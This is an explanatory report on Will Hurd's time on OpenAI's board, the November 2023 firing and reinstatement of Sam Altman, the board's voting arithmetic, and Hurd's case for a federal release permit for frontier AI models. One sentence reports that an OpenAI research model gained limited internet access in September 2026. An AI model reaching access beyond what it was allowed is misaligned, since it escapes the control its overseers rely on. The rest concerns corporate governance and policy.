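# Will Hurd on Sam Altman's firing and the governance of OpenAI

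## What was Hurd's role at OpenAI, and what happened after he left?

Will Hurd, an American politician and former intelligence officer, sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, from May 2021 to June 2023. On 17 November 2023, about five months after he left, the board removed OpenAI's chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board. Hurd wrote about the episode in an op-ed for Politico Magazine in January 2024.

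Hurd studied computer science at Texas A&M University and worked for the CIA from 2000 to 2009. He then represented a Texas district in the House of Representatives as a Republican from January 2015 to January 2021. In Congress he chaired a subcommittee on information technology and co-wrote bipartisan legislation that outlined a national strategy for AI.

OpenAI (2021) announced Hurd's appointment on 3 May 2021, four months after he left Congress. It said that building general-purpose AI for everyone's benefit takes expertise in public policy as well as technology. Altman said Hurd brought a "rare combination of expertise", and Greg Brockman, then chairman and chief technology officer, ranked him among the leading experts on AI policy. Hurd praised the staff's scientific advances and their commitment to developing AI responsibly, and called OpenAI a "thoughtful, values-driven company". Such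 praise is customary in press releases, so it is weak evidence of what Altman and Hurd thought of each other's judgement. Still, Hurd began by publicly endorsing how OpenAI worked.

### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a tax-exempt charity that later formed a business under its control. The charity's directors, the nonprofit board, had a duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn and solve problems as broadly as people do, benefits all of humanity.

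By 2019 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, far more than they expected to raise as a charity. They created a capped-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn. OpenAI (2019) set the limit for the first round of investors at 100 times their stake. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also agreed in writing that the company's obligation to its charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake.

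TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a longer legal chain. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit side, while a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors. Control ran down the chain from the nonprofit board, and money came in at lower levels. Even Microsoft had no seat on the board, although it held 49 percent of the for-profit arm, according to Crouse (2023), in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*, and had invested $13 billion, according to Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

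Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out. The bylaws of January 2016, which OpenAI attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, made the directors the nonprofit's only voting members. Only they could elect a director or remove one, with or without cause.

Those bylaws set different rules for removing a director and dismissing the chief executive, a difference that matters for November 2023. A majority of all the directors could remove a director by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or warning the others. The chief executive served at the pleasure of the board, which could dismiss him by majority vote at a meeting. But a special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and acting without a meeting required every director's signature. A majority could get around these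 requirements by first removing its opponents from the board by written consent, then dismissing the chief executive with the signatures of all the remaining directors.

OpenAI must have amended these bylaws, because they allowed no more than seven directors and the board later had nine. The majority rule seems to have stayed in place. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a newsletter item about documents from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit, reports that firing the chief executive required a simple majority of the nonprofit board until OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025. A newsletter is weak evidence for a legal point, but this one agrees with the older bylaws.

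### From nine directors to six

The day after Altman's removal, Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, pieced together the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages. OpenAI reported ten directors for 2021. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, had resigned that autumn because his wife was helping to start a competitor, Anthropic. The other nine were still there when 2023 began. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The six outsiders were

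- Will Hurd;
- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn;
- Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink;
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora;
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur;
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left in the first half of 2023. Hoffman announced his exit in March, citing conflicts with his investments, though Loeber dates the exit to January based on Hoffman's LinkedIn profile. Zilis left in March.

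Accounts of when Hurd left OpenAI's board differ by a few weeks. He stepped down in June to run for president, according to The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board*, and he declared his candidacy on 22 June. His departure became public only on 13 July, in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023). Loeber gives 13 July as the resignation date, probably because the press reported it that day.

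Loeber also found it puzzling that Hurd gave up the seat for a campaign that lasted only until October. A simple explanation is that American charities may not take part in campaigns for public office, a ban that OpenAI's founders had written into its certificate of incorporation. The ban does not obviously stop a director from running in a private capacity, but it gives any candidate a good reason to leave. When Hurd dropped out of the race on 9 October, less than six weeks before the firing, OpenAI had filled none of the three empty seats. A reader commenting on Loeber's essay, citing newspaper reports, attributes this to a stalemate among the remaining directors over whom to appoint.

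All three members who left were outsiders, so their departures changed the board's balance as well as its size. When the board had nine members, five of the six outsiders could have dismissed the chief executive without any employee's vote. Once it had shrunk to six, the three remaining outsiders needed an insider to vote with them, and in November Sutskever did.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman lost his board seat and the chairmanship, and quit the company the same day. The announcement gave no vote tally but listed Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the remaining directors. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) attributed the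 decision to those four. Four is the smallest majority of a six-member board, so any one of them could have blocked the decision by refusing.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Confino cites. Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday the board instead replaced Murati, who favoured his return, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team.

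In a letter released on Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Confino counted more than 700 signatories out of roughly 750 employees that evening; the usual figure is now 745 out of about 770, or some 97 percent. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Meanwhile, an OpenAI representative contacted Hurd.

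The letter had no formal force. Three of the four remaining directors could form a majority without Sutskever, and neither staff nor investors could vote them out. But Nadella had said that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join, and Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI ran on. The directors could have kept their seats but lost almost all of the company's staff.

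The board gave way on 21 November. Early the next day OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, Fortune (2023) reported, with an initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the previous board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point. OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

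OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

### Would Hurd's vote have mattered?

Loeber thought the firing less likely to have happened if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been on the board. The arithmetic supports that for two or three of them, but not for one. Suppose that the same four directors wanted Altman out, that every director took part, and that a simple majority decided:

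| Which of the three stay | Size of board | Votes needed | Are the four enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Hurd alone | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Any two | 8 | 5 | No, they need one more |
| All three | 9 | 5 | No, they need one more |

Hurd's vote alone could not have prevented Altman's removal. If he had stayed on the board and sided with Altman, the four directors who voted for removal would still have won, four to three instead of four to two. If he had sided with the four, they would have had a vote to spare, and the firing would not have depended on Sutskever, who changed his mind within three days.

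If two of the three had stayed, the four would have needed a fifth vote from one of them. Hurd and Hoffman, for instance, could have blocked the removal only if both opposed it. On the full board of nine, all three would have had to oppose the removal to block it.

The result depends partly on the assumption that every director took part. Under the 2016 bylaws, a vote at a meeting needed only a majority of the directors present, so four votes would have been enough on an eight-member board if one opponent was missing. This is plausible because Brockman, the chairman, has said he did not know about the meeting at which his colleagues fired Altman. The notice rule was meant to prevent meetings held without a director's knowledge, and a removal that broke it could have been challenged. Acting in writing instead of at a meeting avoided this problem but required a majority of the whole board,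 which is the number in the table.

The vote count also doesn't show how Hurd might have influenced the other directors. If he had voted against removal and persuaded one of the four to do the same, a board of seven would not have removed Altman. He might have pressed for the fuller inquiry that WilmerHale later found missing, or warned that the staff would revolt, but he might also have agreed with the four.

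It is not known how Hurd would have voted. His views on regulation are a poor guide, although he had proposed strict regulation of AI as a candidate in September 2023. WilmerHale concluded that the board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development.

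## What did Hurd say about the board's decision to fire Altman?

Hurd's earliest known public comment on the firing dates from 30 January 2024, more than ten weeks after it happened. *I Was on the Board of OpenAI* (Hurd, 2024), an op-ed published that day in Politico Magazine, mostly argues for AI regulation and has eight sentences on the firing. Hurd was also a guest that day on the POLITICO Tech podcast, in an episode titled *Will Hurd on his time at Open AI* (2024), which was also advertised as being about regulation. The op-ed's full text circulates as a repost. The Hill's quotations from the original match the repost word for word, but they include none of the eight sentences on the firing.

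### What he asserted and what he only asked

Hurd begins by calling the episode a "governance debacle" and says it was "troubling" because of the board's responsibilities. Just before this, he recalls that the directors took the dangers of AGI very seriously, and that most of their conversations in his time were about safety and alignment, which he describes as making sure AI follows human intention. So his worry is that a board with this job fell apart in public. "Debacle" describes how the episode went, and the word would fit whether the board had good reasons and handled them badly or had no good reasons at all.

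The next four sentences of the op-ed are factual. Hurd says that he left the board on 1 June 2023, that four of the six directors later removed their chairman and fired Altman, that the board took Altman back after the staff threatened to quit, and that OpenAI now had three directors. He leaves out Microsoft, so a reader who had only the op-ed would think that the employees alone forced Altman's return. Metz, Isaac and Griffith, in *Sam Altman is said to be discussing return to OpenAI*, cite a person with knowledge of the talks who described Microsoft as leading the pressure to bring him back.

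Hurd then makes his main complaint: "We still don't really know why the board did what they did." This assertion can be checked against later evidence.

Hurd ends with two questions that he says OpenAI has to answer. The first is whether the company's structure is too complicated, and the second is "Should four people be able to run a $90 billion company into the ground?" He answers neither. The second is hard to answer yes to because it presupposes that the four directors were the ones wrecking the company. Employees would have done much of the damage by leaving, and Microsoft by hiring them. Someone who sided with the directors could have asked whether a chief executive should be able to survive a lawful vote to dismiss him. He words the question against the board, but he does not say that directors should not have this power.

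Hurd does not say in the op-ed that Altman deserved to lose his job or to get it back. He names none of the four directors who fired Altman and does not accuse them of bad faith or of breaking the rules. He comes closest to criticising them two paragraphs after the passage on the firing, when he writes that the governance of this technology "can't be left to the whims of a few people". The placement makes "whims" seem like a criticism of the directors, but POLITICO Tech summarised the op-ed as a warning about "a few Silicon Valley players", which would describe Altman at least as well as the people who fired him.

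### Are his figures right?

Most of them are.

| Hurd's figure | How it compares with the facts |
|---|---|
| Four of six directors | Correct |
| Five days to remove the chairman and fire Altman | Wrong: both happened on 17 November. Five days is roughly how long Altman was out |
| Over 90 percent of employees threatened to quit | Correct: between 93 and 97 percent, depending on the count |
| A new board of three, with one holdover | Correct in January 2024 |
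| A $90 billion company | Rounded up from about $86 billion, the valuation in a share sale that had not yet closed |

Hurd mistakenly describes the board as making two decisions over five days. According to Brockman's timeline in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023), one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman on Thursday night, and the board told Altman by noon on Friday that he was fired. Brockman heard shortly afterwards. Metz and colleagues add that the directors asked Altman to join a video meeting and fired him immediately. This shorter timeline strengthens Hurd's complaint if he is objecting to a rushed process.

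The $90 billion figure comes from a share sale led by Thrive Capital, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On the day of the firing, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) described OpenAI as a $29 billion startup, presumably using the price from an earlier deal. The Information reported that the firing put the share sale at risk, and later that it would go ahead now that Altman was back. Investors had been willing to pay the higher price with Altman in charge, so OpenAI would probably have lost some of that value by firing him, however carefully the board had acted.

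OpenAI did not collapse, but the danger was real. Bloomberg News reported that several investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. The Information reported that more than a hundred OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic, a competitor.

### Do we now know why the board did it?

Hurd wrote that nobody really knew why the board fired Altman, and at the time he was roughly right. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour but had given no examples. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance". Reporters had offered several theories. Metz and colleagues wrote that Sutskever feared Altman was paying too little attention to the technology's dangers, and also resented his own shrinking role. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a possible breakthrough, and The Washington Post reported that senior staff had complained of abusive behaviour by Altman. These theories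 could all be partly true, but the directors had not publicly confirmed any of them.

Hurd included himself among those who did not know why the board had fired Altman, even though he had served with all four directors until June and OpenAI had been in touch with him during the crisis. Either nobody had told him the reasons, he had heard an explanation and found it unconvincing, or he was being discreet.

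The directors had reasons they could put into words. In text messages that came out at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Murati told Altman that weekend that the board had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. By Sunday morning, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was emailing Nadella and other colleagues his own explanation of why the board had acted. Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes documents from court cases, has reproduced the message.

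The first official explanation for Altman's firing came in March 2024, when the law firm WilmerHale attributed it to a loss of trust. The firm also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published a summary, but neither the company nor the firm released a written report. According to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputed this. The public therefore learned the general reason for the firing but not what Altman had allegedly misled the directors about.

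Toner gave examples two months later in an interview with The TED AI Show, a podcast. Lawler (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*, reported her saying that "outright lying" had made it impossible to trust Altman. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported that she also complained about how the board learned of ChatGPT. Toner added that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman to the directors and had given them screenshots to support their accounts.

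Toner was one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, so her account is strong evidence of what they believed but weaker evidence that they were right. Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, responded for the company that he was disappointed she kept returning to the matter, and he pointed to WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not driven the decision. That finding contradicts her less directly than it may appear to, because a director can think a product is safe and still conclude that she cannot rely on a chief executive who misreports how the company checks it.

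The New Yorker investigation showed that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier at the board's request, with about 70 annotated pages of internal messages, documents and photos. They accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of misrepresenting facts to senior managers and the board, particularly about safety. The dossier makes it hard to argue that the board acted on a whim, but Altman's accusers chose what went into it, and its length doesn't prove that the accusations were fair.

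Former directors criticised Altman's honesty and integrity under oath at the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing. Murati said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her testimony is perhaps the most telling, because she had no vote in November 2023 and had worked to bring Altman back, so she was not defending her own decision. However, she and Sutskever have both since founded competing AI companies. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own company, xAI. The jury did not have to decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman, because the case was about Musk's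 claims against OpenAI.

This evidence answers Hurd's complaint about the board's reasons. The directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, and some of their examples are now public. People still disagree about whether the examples were accurate and whether they justified firing him.

The evidence on the board's process is mixed. Sutskever's year of doubts and the dossier suggest that the firing took longer to prepare than the sudden announcement implied. But WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry, and the directors gave Altman no real chance to respond at the meeting where they fired him. They also kept their case from the people whose support they needed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives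 and employees that he should go. Hurd's puzzlement in January 2024 fits this account. He was a former colleague of all four directors and could not explain the decision ten weeks later, so OpenAI's staff had little reason to accept it within a weekend.

### Who wanted Hurd's help in November 2023?

The New York Times reported on Sunday 19 November that an OpenAI representative had asked Hurd to be present during the talks over Altman's return. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI* that Hurd was at the company's San Francisco headquarters that day, when Altman and Brockman were also there to negotiate, but gives no source for Hurd's presence. It is also unclear who at OpenAI wanted him at the talks, or why. Murati and other senior executives were pushing for a new board by then, so the request may well have come from people who wanted Altman back.

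Two days later, Albergotti (2023) reported in Semafor's *Wide search for new OpenAI directors underway* that a group advising Altman had contacted Hurd in its search for new directors. The group included Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and a close friend of Altman's. It had also approached Eric Ries, an entrepreneur, and Bret Taylor, who became chairman within a day or so. Hurd did not get a seat. There is no public account of whether he wanted one or how he replied.

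Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also discussed candidates for a new board with Altman in a text thread included in a trial exhibit. Scott's response to one candidate, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene, was a "strong, strong no", GeekWire reported. Searches so far have found no trial exhibit that names Hurd and no remark he made in November or December 2023 about the firing. A full search of the exhibits, his posts on X, and Texas newspapers and broadcasts might still find either.

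Hurd says in the op-ed that he used to sit on OpenAI's board, but he does not mention that Altman's advisers had approached him about new directors. Nor does he describe his personal relations with Altman or with the four directors who fired him. He should have disclosed the approach, since it gives readers a reason for caution when he criticises the directors whom Altman's side wanted to replace. The reason is modest, because Albergotti describes the list of people contacted as large, and Hurd uses the op-ed to argue that companies such as OpenAI should need a government permit before they release their most powerful models, rather than to defend Altman.

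## Did Hurd think a nonprofit board could govern a frontier lab?

Hurd has not directly answered this question in public. In the op-ed he asks whether OpenAI's structure is "too complicated" but does not answer. He wants the government to set limits for every frontier lab, meaning any company that develops the most capable AI models of its time. He does not propose abolishing the nonprofit, enlarging its board or giving investors a vote. So he probably thought that no board could govern such a lab alone, whether it answered to a charity or to shareholders.

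### What did the directors know?

Hurd's worry began while he was a director. The Hill quotes him as being "freaked out by a briefing" about GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. That had happened to him only once before in more than two decades of national security work. He considered GPT-4 the "first step in the process" of reaching AGI. The briefing and his recollection that the board talked mostly about safety and alignment suggest that the directors had a good idea of what was coming.

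Toner, who joined the board a few months after Hurd, describes it as badly informed. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when Hurd had been a director for a year and a half. Zilis, who was also on the board then, testified in 2026 that it "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk, has four children with him and was testifying in his lawsuit, but Toner had made the same complaint two years earlier.

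Toner's claims about GPT-4 are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review potentially risky models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* cites The New Yorker's report that Toner asked for documentation and found that the committee had not approved the most controversial enhancements.

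"I was used to the board not being informed about things," Toner said in a deposition that Musk's lawyers played at the trial. Local News Matters (2026) reported from the courtroom that her complaint about an unannounced release concerned "ChatGPT-4". That is hard to reconcile with Hurd's briefing, or with Altman discussing GPT-4's features with the board months before its release, so the reporter probably confused ChatGPT with GPT-4.

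Taylor and Summers, two of the directors who took over after the firing, replied in The Economist in 2024 that they did not accept Toner's claims about events at OpenAI. They pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair point about how important the launch seemed at the time, but it doesn't show whether anyone told the directors. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" over six months of almost daily contact, but that doesn't show how he had treated their predecessors. Neither point addresses the GPT-4 approvals. WilmerHale may have looked into those, since OpenAI says the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but without a written report outsiders can't see what it concluded.

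Hurd and Toner can both be right, because Hurd describes what the directors discussed and Toner describes what management told them. The directors could have discussed safety at every meeting while relying on a false list of approved features. Hurd's briefing is consistent with this, since a director can learn from a demonstration how capable a model is without learning whether the safety committee approved it.

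McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. They did inform it about some things. When the directors considered a deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company, they knew that Altman and Brockman had a financial interest in it. Zilis also voted on Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Perhaps the directors heard about contracts because contracts needed their vote, while a product launch could go ahead without one.

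Even a director who wanted to check a safety concern had to go through the staff. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes testing an early version of GPT-4 for the company from August 2022. He worried that OpenAI could not control it and, more than two months later, told a board member. Labenz doesn't name her, but he refers to her as a woman, so she wasn't Hurd. She had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but had never used it. When she looked into his concerns, OpenAI's staff told her not to trust him, and she replied that she would handle the matter internally. OpenAI also removed him from the testing programme for talking to outsiders. This is only Labenz's account. He blames both the company and the director, who he says could have asked for access.

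Hurd is not known to have responded to Toner's claims, and his op-ed appeared four months before her interview. In *National Cybersecurity, AI, and Congress*, an interview with the student magazine Harvard Political Review, he calls ChatGPT's release "a moment in history" but does not mention when the board heard about it. He had also left the board by the time relations broke down. In remarks quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, Toner said the directors were talking "pretty seriously" about firing Altman by October 2023.

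### From the firing to the law

Hurd does not set out his case for regulation as a formal argument, but it can be put in four steps:

1. AGI could help with problems such as climate change and disease, but if nobody checks it, the consequences could be "as impactful and irreversible as those of nuclear war".
2. The firing showed that a few people could upend the leading AI company.
3. The governance of this technology therefore "can't be left to the whims of a few people".
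4. So the law has to set the limits.

The second step is well supported. Murati, who ran OpenAI for part of that weekend, testified that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

The inference from there to the third step is weaker. One firing at a company with an unusual legal structure is limited evidence about how AI companies in general are run. The directors were also deciding who should be chief executive, not whether to release a dangerous model. A law about releases would not have stopped them from dismissing Altman or the staff from revolting. Someone could accept everything Hurd says about the firing and conclude only that OpenAI should have filled its empty board seats and the directors should have explained themselves.

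Hurd's conclusion doesn't depend on the firing. If AGI could do as much damage as a nuclear war, the public has a good claim to a say in it even when the board works well, because a competent board is still a few unelected people. Hurd had called for strict regulation before the firing, which gave him a vivid example of a problem he already believed existed.

Hurd's argument therefore depends mostly on its first step, a forecast about a technology that did not yet exist. He supports the forecast mainly by analogy. In the Harvard interview he compares AGI to nuclear fission, which can provide almost unlimited power or weapons that could destroy the world. The analogy explains why he wants outside control without wanting development to stop, but it doesn't show that AGI will be that dangerous.

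Hurd may have said more about OpenAI's structure on POLITICO Tech, but no transcript has turned up, and the episode summary on the show's page doesn't mention the nonprofit.

### A permit before release

Hurd's first remedy is to apply existing law to AI without exemptions. He says in the Harvard interview that the United States was wrong to exempt software from product liability law and then to give social media special treatment. (He mistakenly says social media was carved out of the Communications Decency Act. A section of that act protects the platforms.) He also wants developers to pay creators for the work they train on.

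Ordinary liability has an advantage over a nonprofit board because a court can hold a company responsible whether or not its directors knew what was going on. But courts mostly act after the damage, which is little use if the damage is irreversible. Under Hurd's second remedy, developers would need a permit from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards, before releasing a powerful model.

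Hurd compares this to the permit a company needs "to build a nuclear power plant or a parking lot". Those permits are very different, since a reactor licence can take years, and he never quite says which one a permit for AI should resemble. He told the Harvard interviewer that it should be "a quick process", which sounds more like a parking lot permit, but his warning about nuclear war suggests something closer to a reactor licence.

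In the same interview he said that a company should need the permit to introduce a system "into society", not to train it. This would leave researchers free to experiment, but it assumes that the serious danger begins at release. Someone could steal a model before then, or the company could lose control of it. OpenAI reported that one of its research models had gained limited internet access in September 2026.

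The incidents that Toner complained about are a useful test of the proposal. One happened after Hurd had left. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one.

| Event | Would a release permit have helped? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | Perhaps not, because the underlying model was already available |
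| GPT-4's unapproved features | Probably, if NIST had asked for proof of the safety reviews |
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Only if a limited test abroad counts as a release |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Only if an updated model needs a new permit |
| Altman's firing | No |

A permit would address some of the board's blind spots, but not the event Hurd cites in arguing for it. NIST would also have to rely partly on what the company told it, as OpenAI's directors did. To do better, it would need the power to test models itself and to punish false statements. NIST is not a licensing agency, so Congress would probably have to give it those powers and the staff to use them. Hurd doesn't discuss this in his known statements.

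No US federal law requires a permit of this kind as of December 2026.

### Two of the directors who fired Altman agree with him

In May 2024, four months after the op-ed, Toner and McCauley also concluded in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024) that governments must regulate AI. Both had joined OpenAI's board "cautiously optimistic" that its structure could be a model for other companies, but they now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they still defended the firing, arguing that the board had a duty to provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission.

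Hurd and his former colleagues Toner and McCauley reach the same conclusion from nearly opposite complaints. Hurd asks whether four people should have so much power over a company, while Toner and McCauley, who were two of the four, found they had too little. The events of November 2023 fit Toner and McCauley's account better, because the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not enforce it against Microsoft and the staff, who had a great deal of money at stake.

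The directors also faced pressures other than profit. At one meeting, senior executives gave them 30 minutes to explain their decision or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Khaleej Times reported that Murati had also pressed them for a fuller justification. If the directors had told the staff that weekend about the GPT-4 approvals, some of the signatories might have hesitated. Toner and McCauley have an obvious reason to blame the structure, since the alternative is to blame the people running it, including themselves.

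They do have a better argument than Hurd for generalising from one company. If any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, they argue, it would have been OpenAI, because it started as a nonprofit and kept the nonprofit in charge when it took investors' money. If the best-protected company failed, the others are unlikely to do better. The argument holds only if OpenAI's design was the best available. A board with its own technical staff might have caught the misreported approvals without depending on one director to ask for the paperwork, and it might have had a stronger case to show employees when it fired Altman.

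Taylor and Summers rejected the two women's account. Yet The Star reported that OpenAI's board agreed with the women that AI requires effective regulation, and that the company had held talks with government officials. So Hurd, two of the directors who fired Altman, and the board that kept him all supported AI regulation in 2024.

Hurd and Altman may not have meant the same thing by it. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, according to a summary Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. When senators asked about a milder idea, having NIST set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Hurd's permit would go further than either proposal, because a company would need the government's approval as well as its own tests.

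## What has Hurd said about OpenAI since, and how has its governance changed?

Hurd speaks much more warmly about OpenAI in his Harvard Political Review interview than in the op-ed. The interview is undated but probably from 2024, because its introduction treats his presidential run, which ended in October 2023, as over and doesn't mention CHAOS Industries, the defence company he joined in October 2024. It could be slightly older than the op-ed, so the warmer tone doesn't show that Hurd changed his mind.

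### The Harvard interview

The student interviewer asked Hurd about his time on OpenAI's board and whether he agreed with "the growing monopolization of AI". Hurd doubted that AI was being monopolised. He recalled that when ChatGPT came out, he and others had expected it to face perhaps one or two rivals, and that many more models had appeared since. He thought generative AI, which produces text and images, might "become a commodity, almost like cloud computing".

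His comparison only partly supports his doubt about monopolies. Customers can choose between cloud suppliers, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market. Hurd had also predicted in a blog post, *What Does AI Stand For?* (2023), that wealth would concentrate among "a few AI tycoons". The two forecasts are compatible if he expects several very rich winners instead of one.

Hurd described the people at OpenAI as "really thoughtful, smart people" building a tool that could help students learn and scientists discover drugs. He was glad to have been part of it. He had also called the company "thoughtful" in OpenAI's 2021 announcement of his appointment, so his public opinion of its staff seems to have stayed favorable after the firing.

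Hurd also said that he and Altman "were friends" around the time Hurd joined the board. He should have told the op-ed's readers this, because he was criticising the board for firing someone who had been his friend. It is unclear from the past tense how close they still were in November 2023.

The interview is less reliable on dates. The published version dates Hurd's departure from Congress and his appointment to OpenAI's board to November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, but both happened in the first half of 2021. The error may be Hurd's or an editor's, since the magazine cut the conversation for length.

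His praise is consistent with the op-ed, since someone can admire the people who run a nuclear plant and still want them to have a licence. His commodity forecast weakens his use of the firing as an example, because if many companies can build powerful models, four directors at one of them matter less than the op-ed implies. But the forecast also strengthens his case for regulation, because even an excellent board at OpenAI can't restrain its competitors.

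### Hurd's work since 2024

Hurd has since worked mainly in defence technology. CHAOS, a Los Angeles startup whose radar tracks drones and missiles, hired him as chief strategy officer, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA-Vet-Turned-Congressman Joins Lonsdale-Backed Defense Startup* (2024). In September 2025 he gave an interview about the company's radar and how yearly federal budgets complicate defence planning. TBPN Digest's summary, *Former CIA spy master and congressman Will Hurd on CHAOS Industries' radar* (2025), does not mention OpenAI.

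Hurd became president of Icon Prime in April 2026, according to Axios' *Austin 3D firm Icon hires Will Hurd* (2026). Icon Prime is a new division of Icon, a Texas company that builds with 3D printers, and it wants to sell robotic construction systems to the US military and NASA. Hurd still has a connection to the AI industry, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *William Hurd* lists him as a director of Personal.AI.

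Searches under Hurd's name found no comments from him in 2025 or 2026 on OpenAI, including its restructuring, the trial of Musk's lawsuit, its Pentagon contract and its safety record. The home page of his website, *Hi, I'm Will Hurd*, doesn't mention these subjects. He may have discussed them somewhere the searches missed, such as a podcast. Without such a comment, his opinion of today's OpenAI is unknown, and it can't be inferred from his jobs at companies that sell to the military.

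The op-ed's two questions, about OpenAI's complexity and how few people control it, still apply to the company today. Hurd is not known to have revisited them, so the answers below are not his.

### Is the structure still too complicated?

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The change removed the cap on investors' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares. Only the Foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them.

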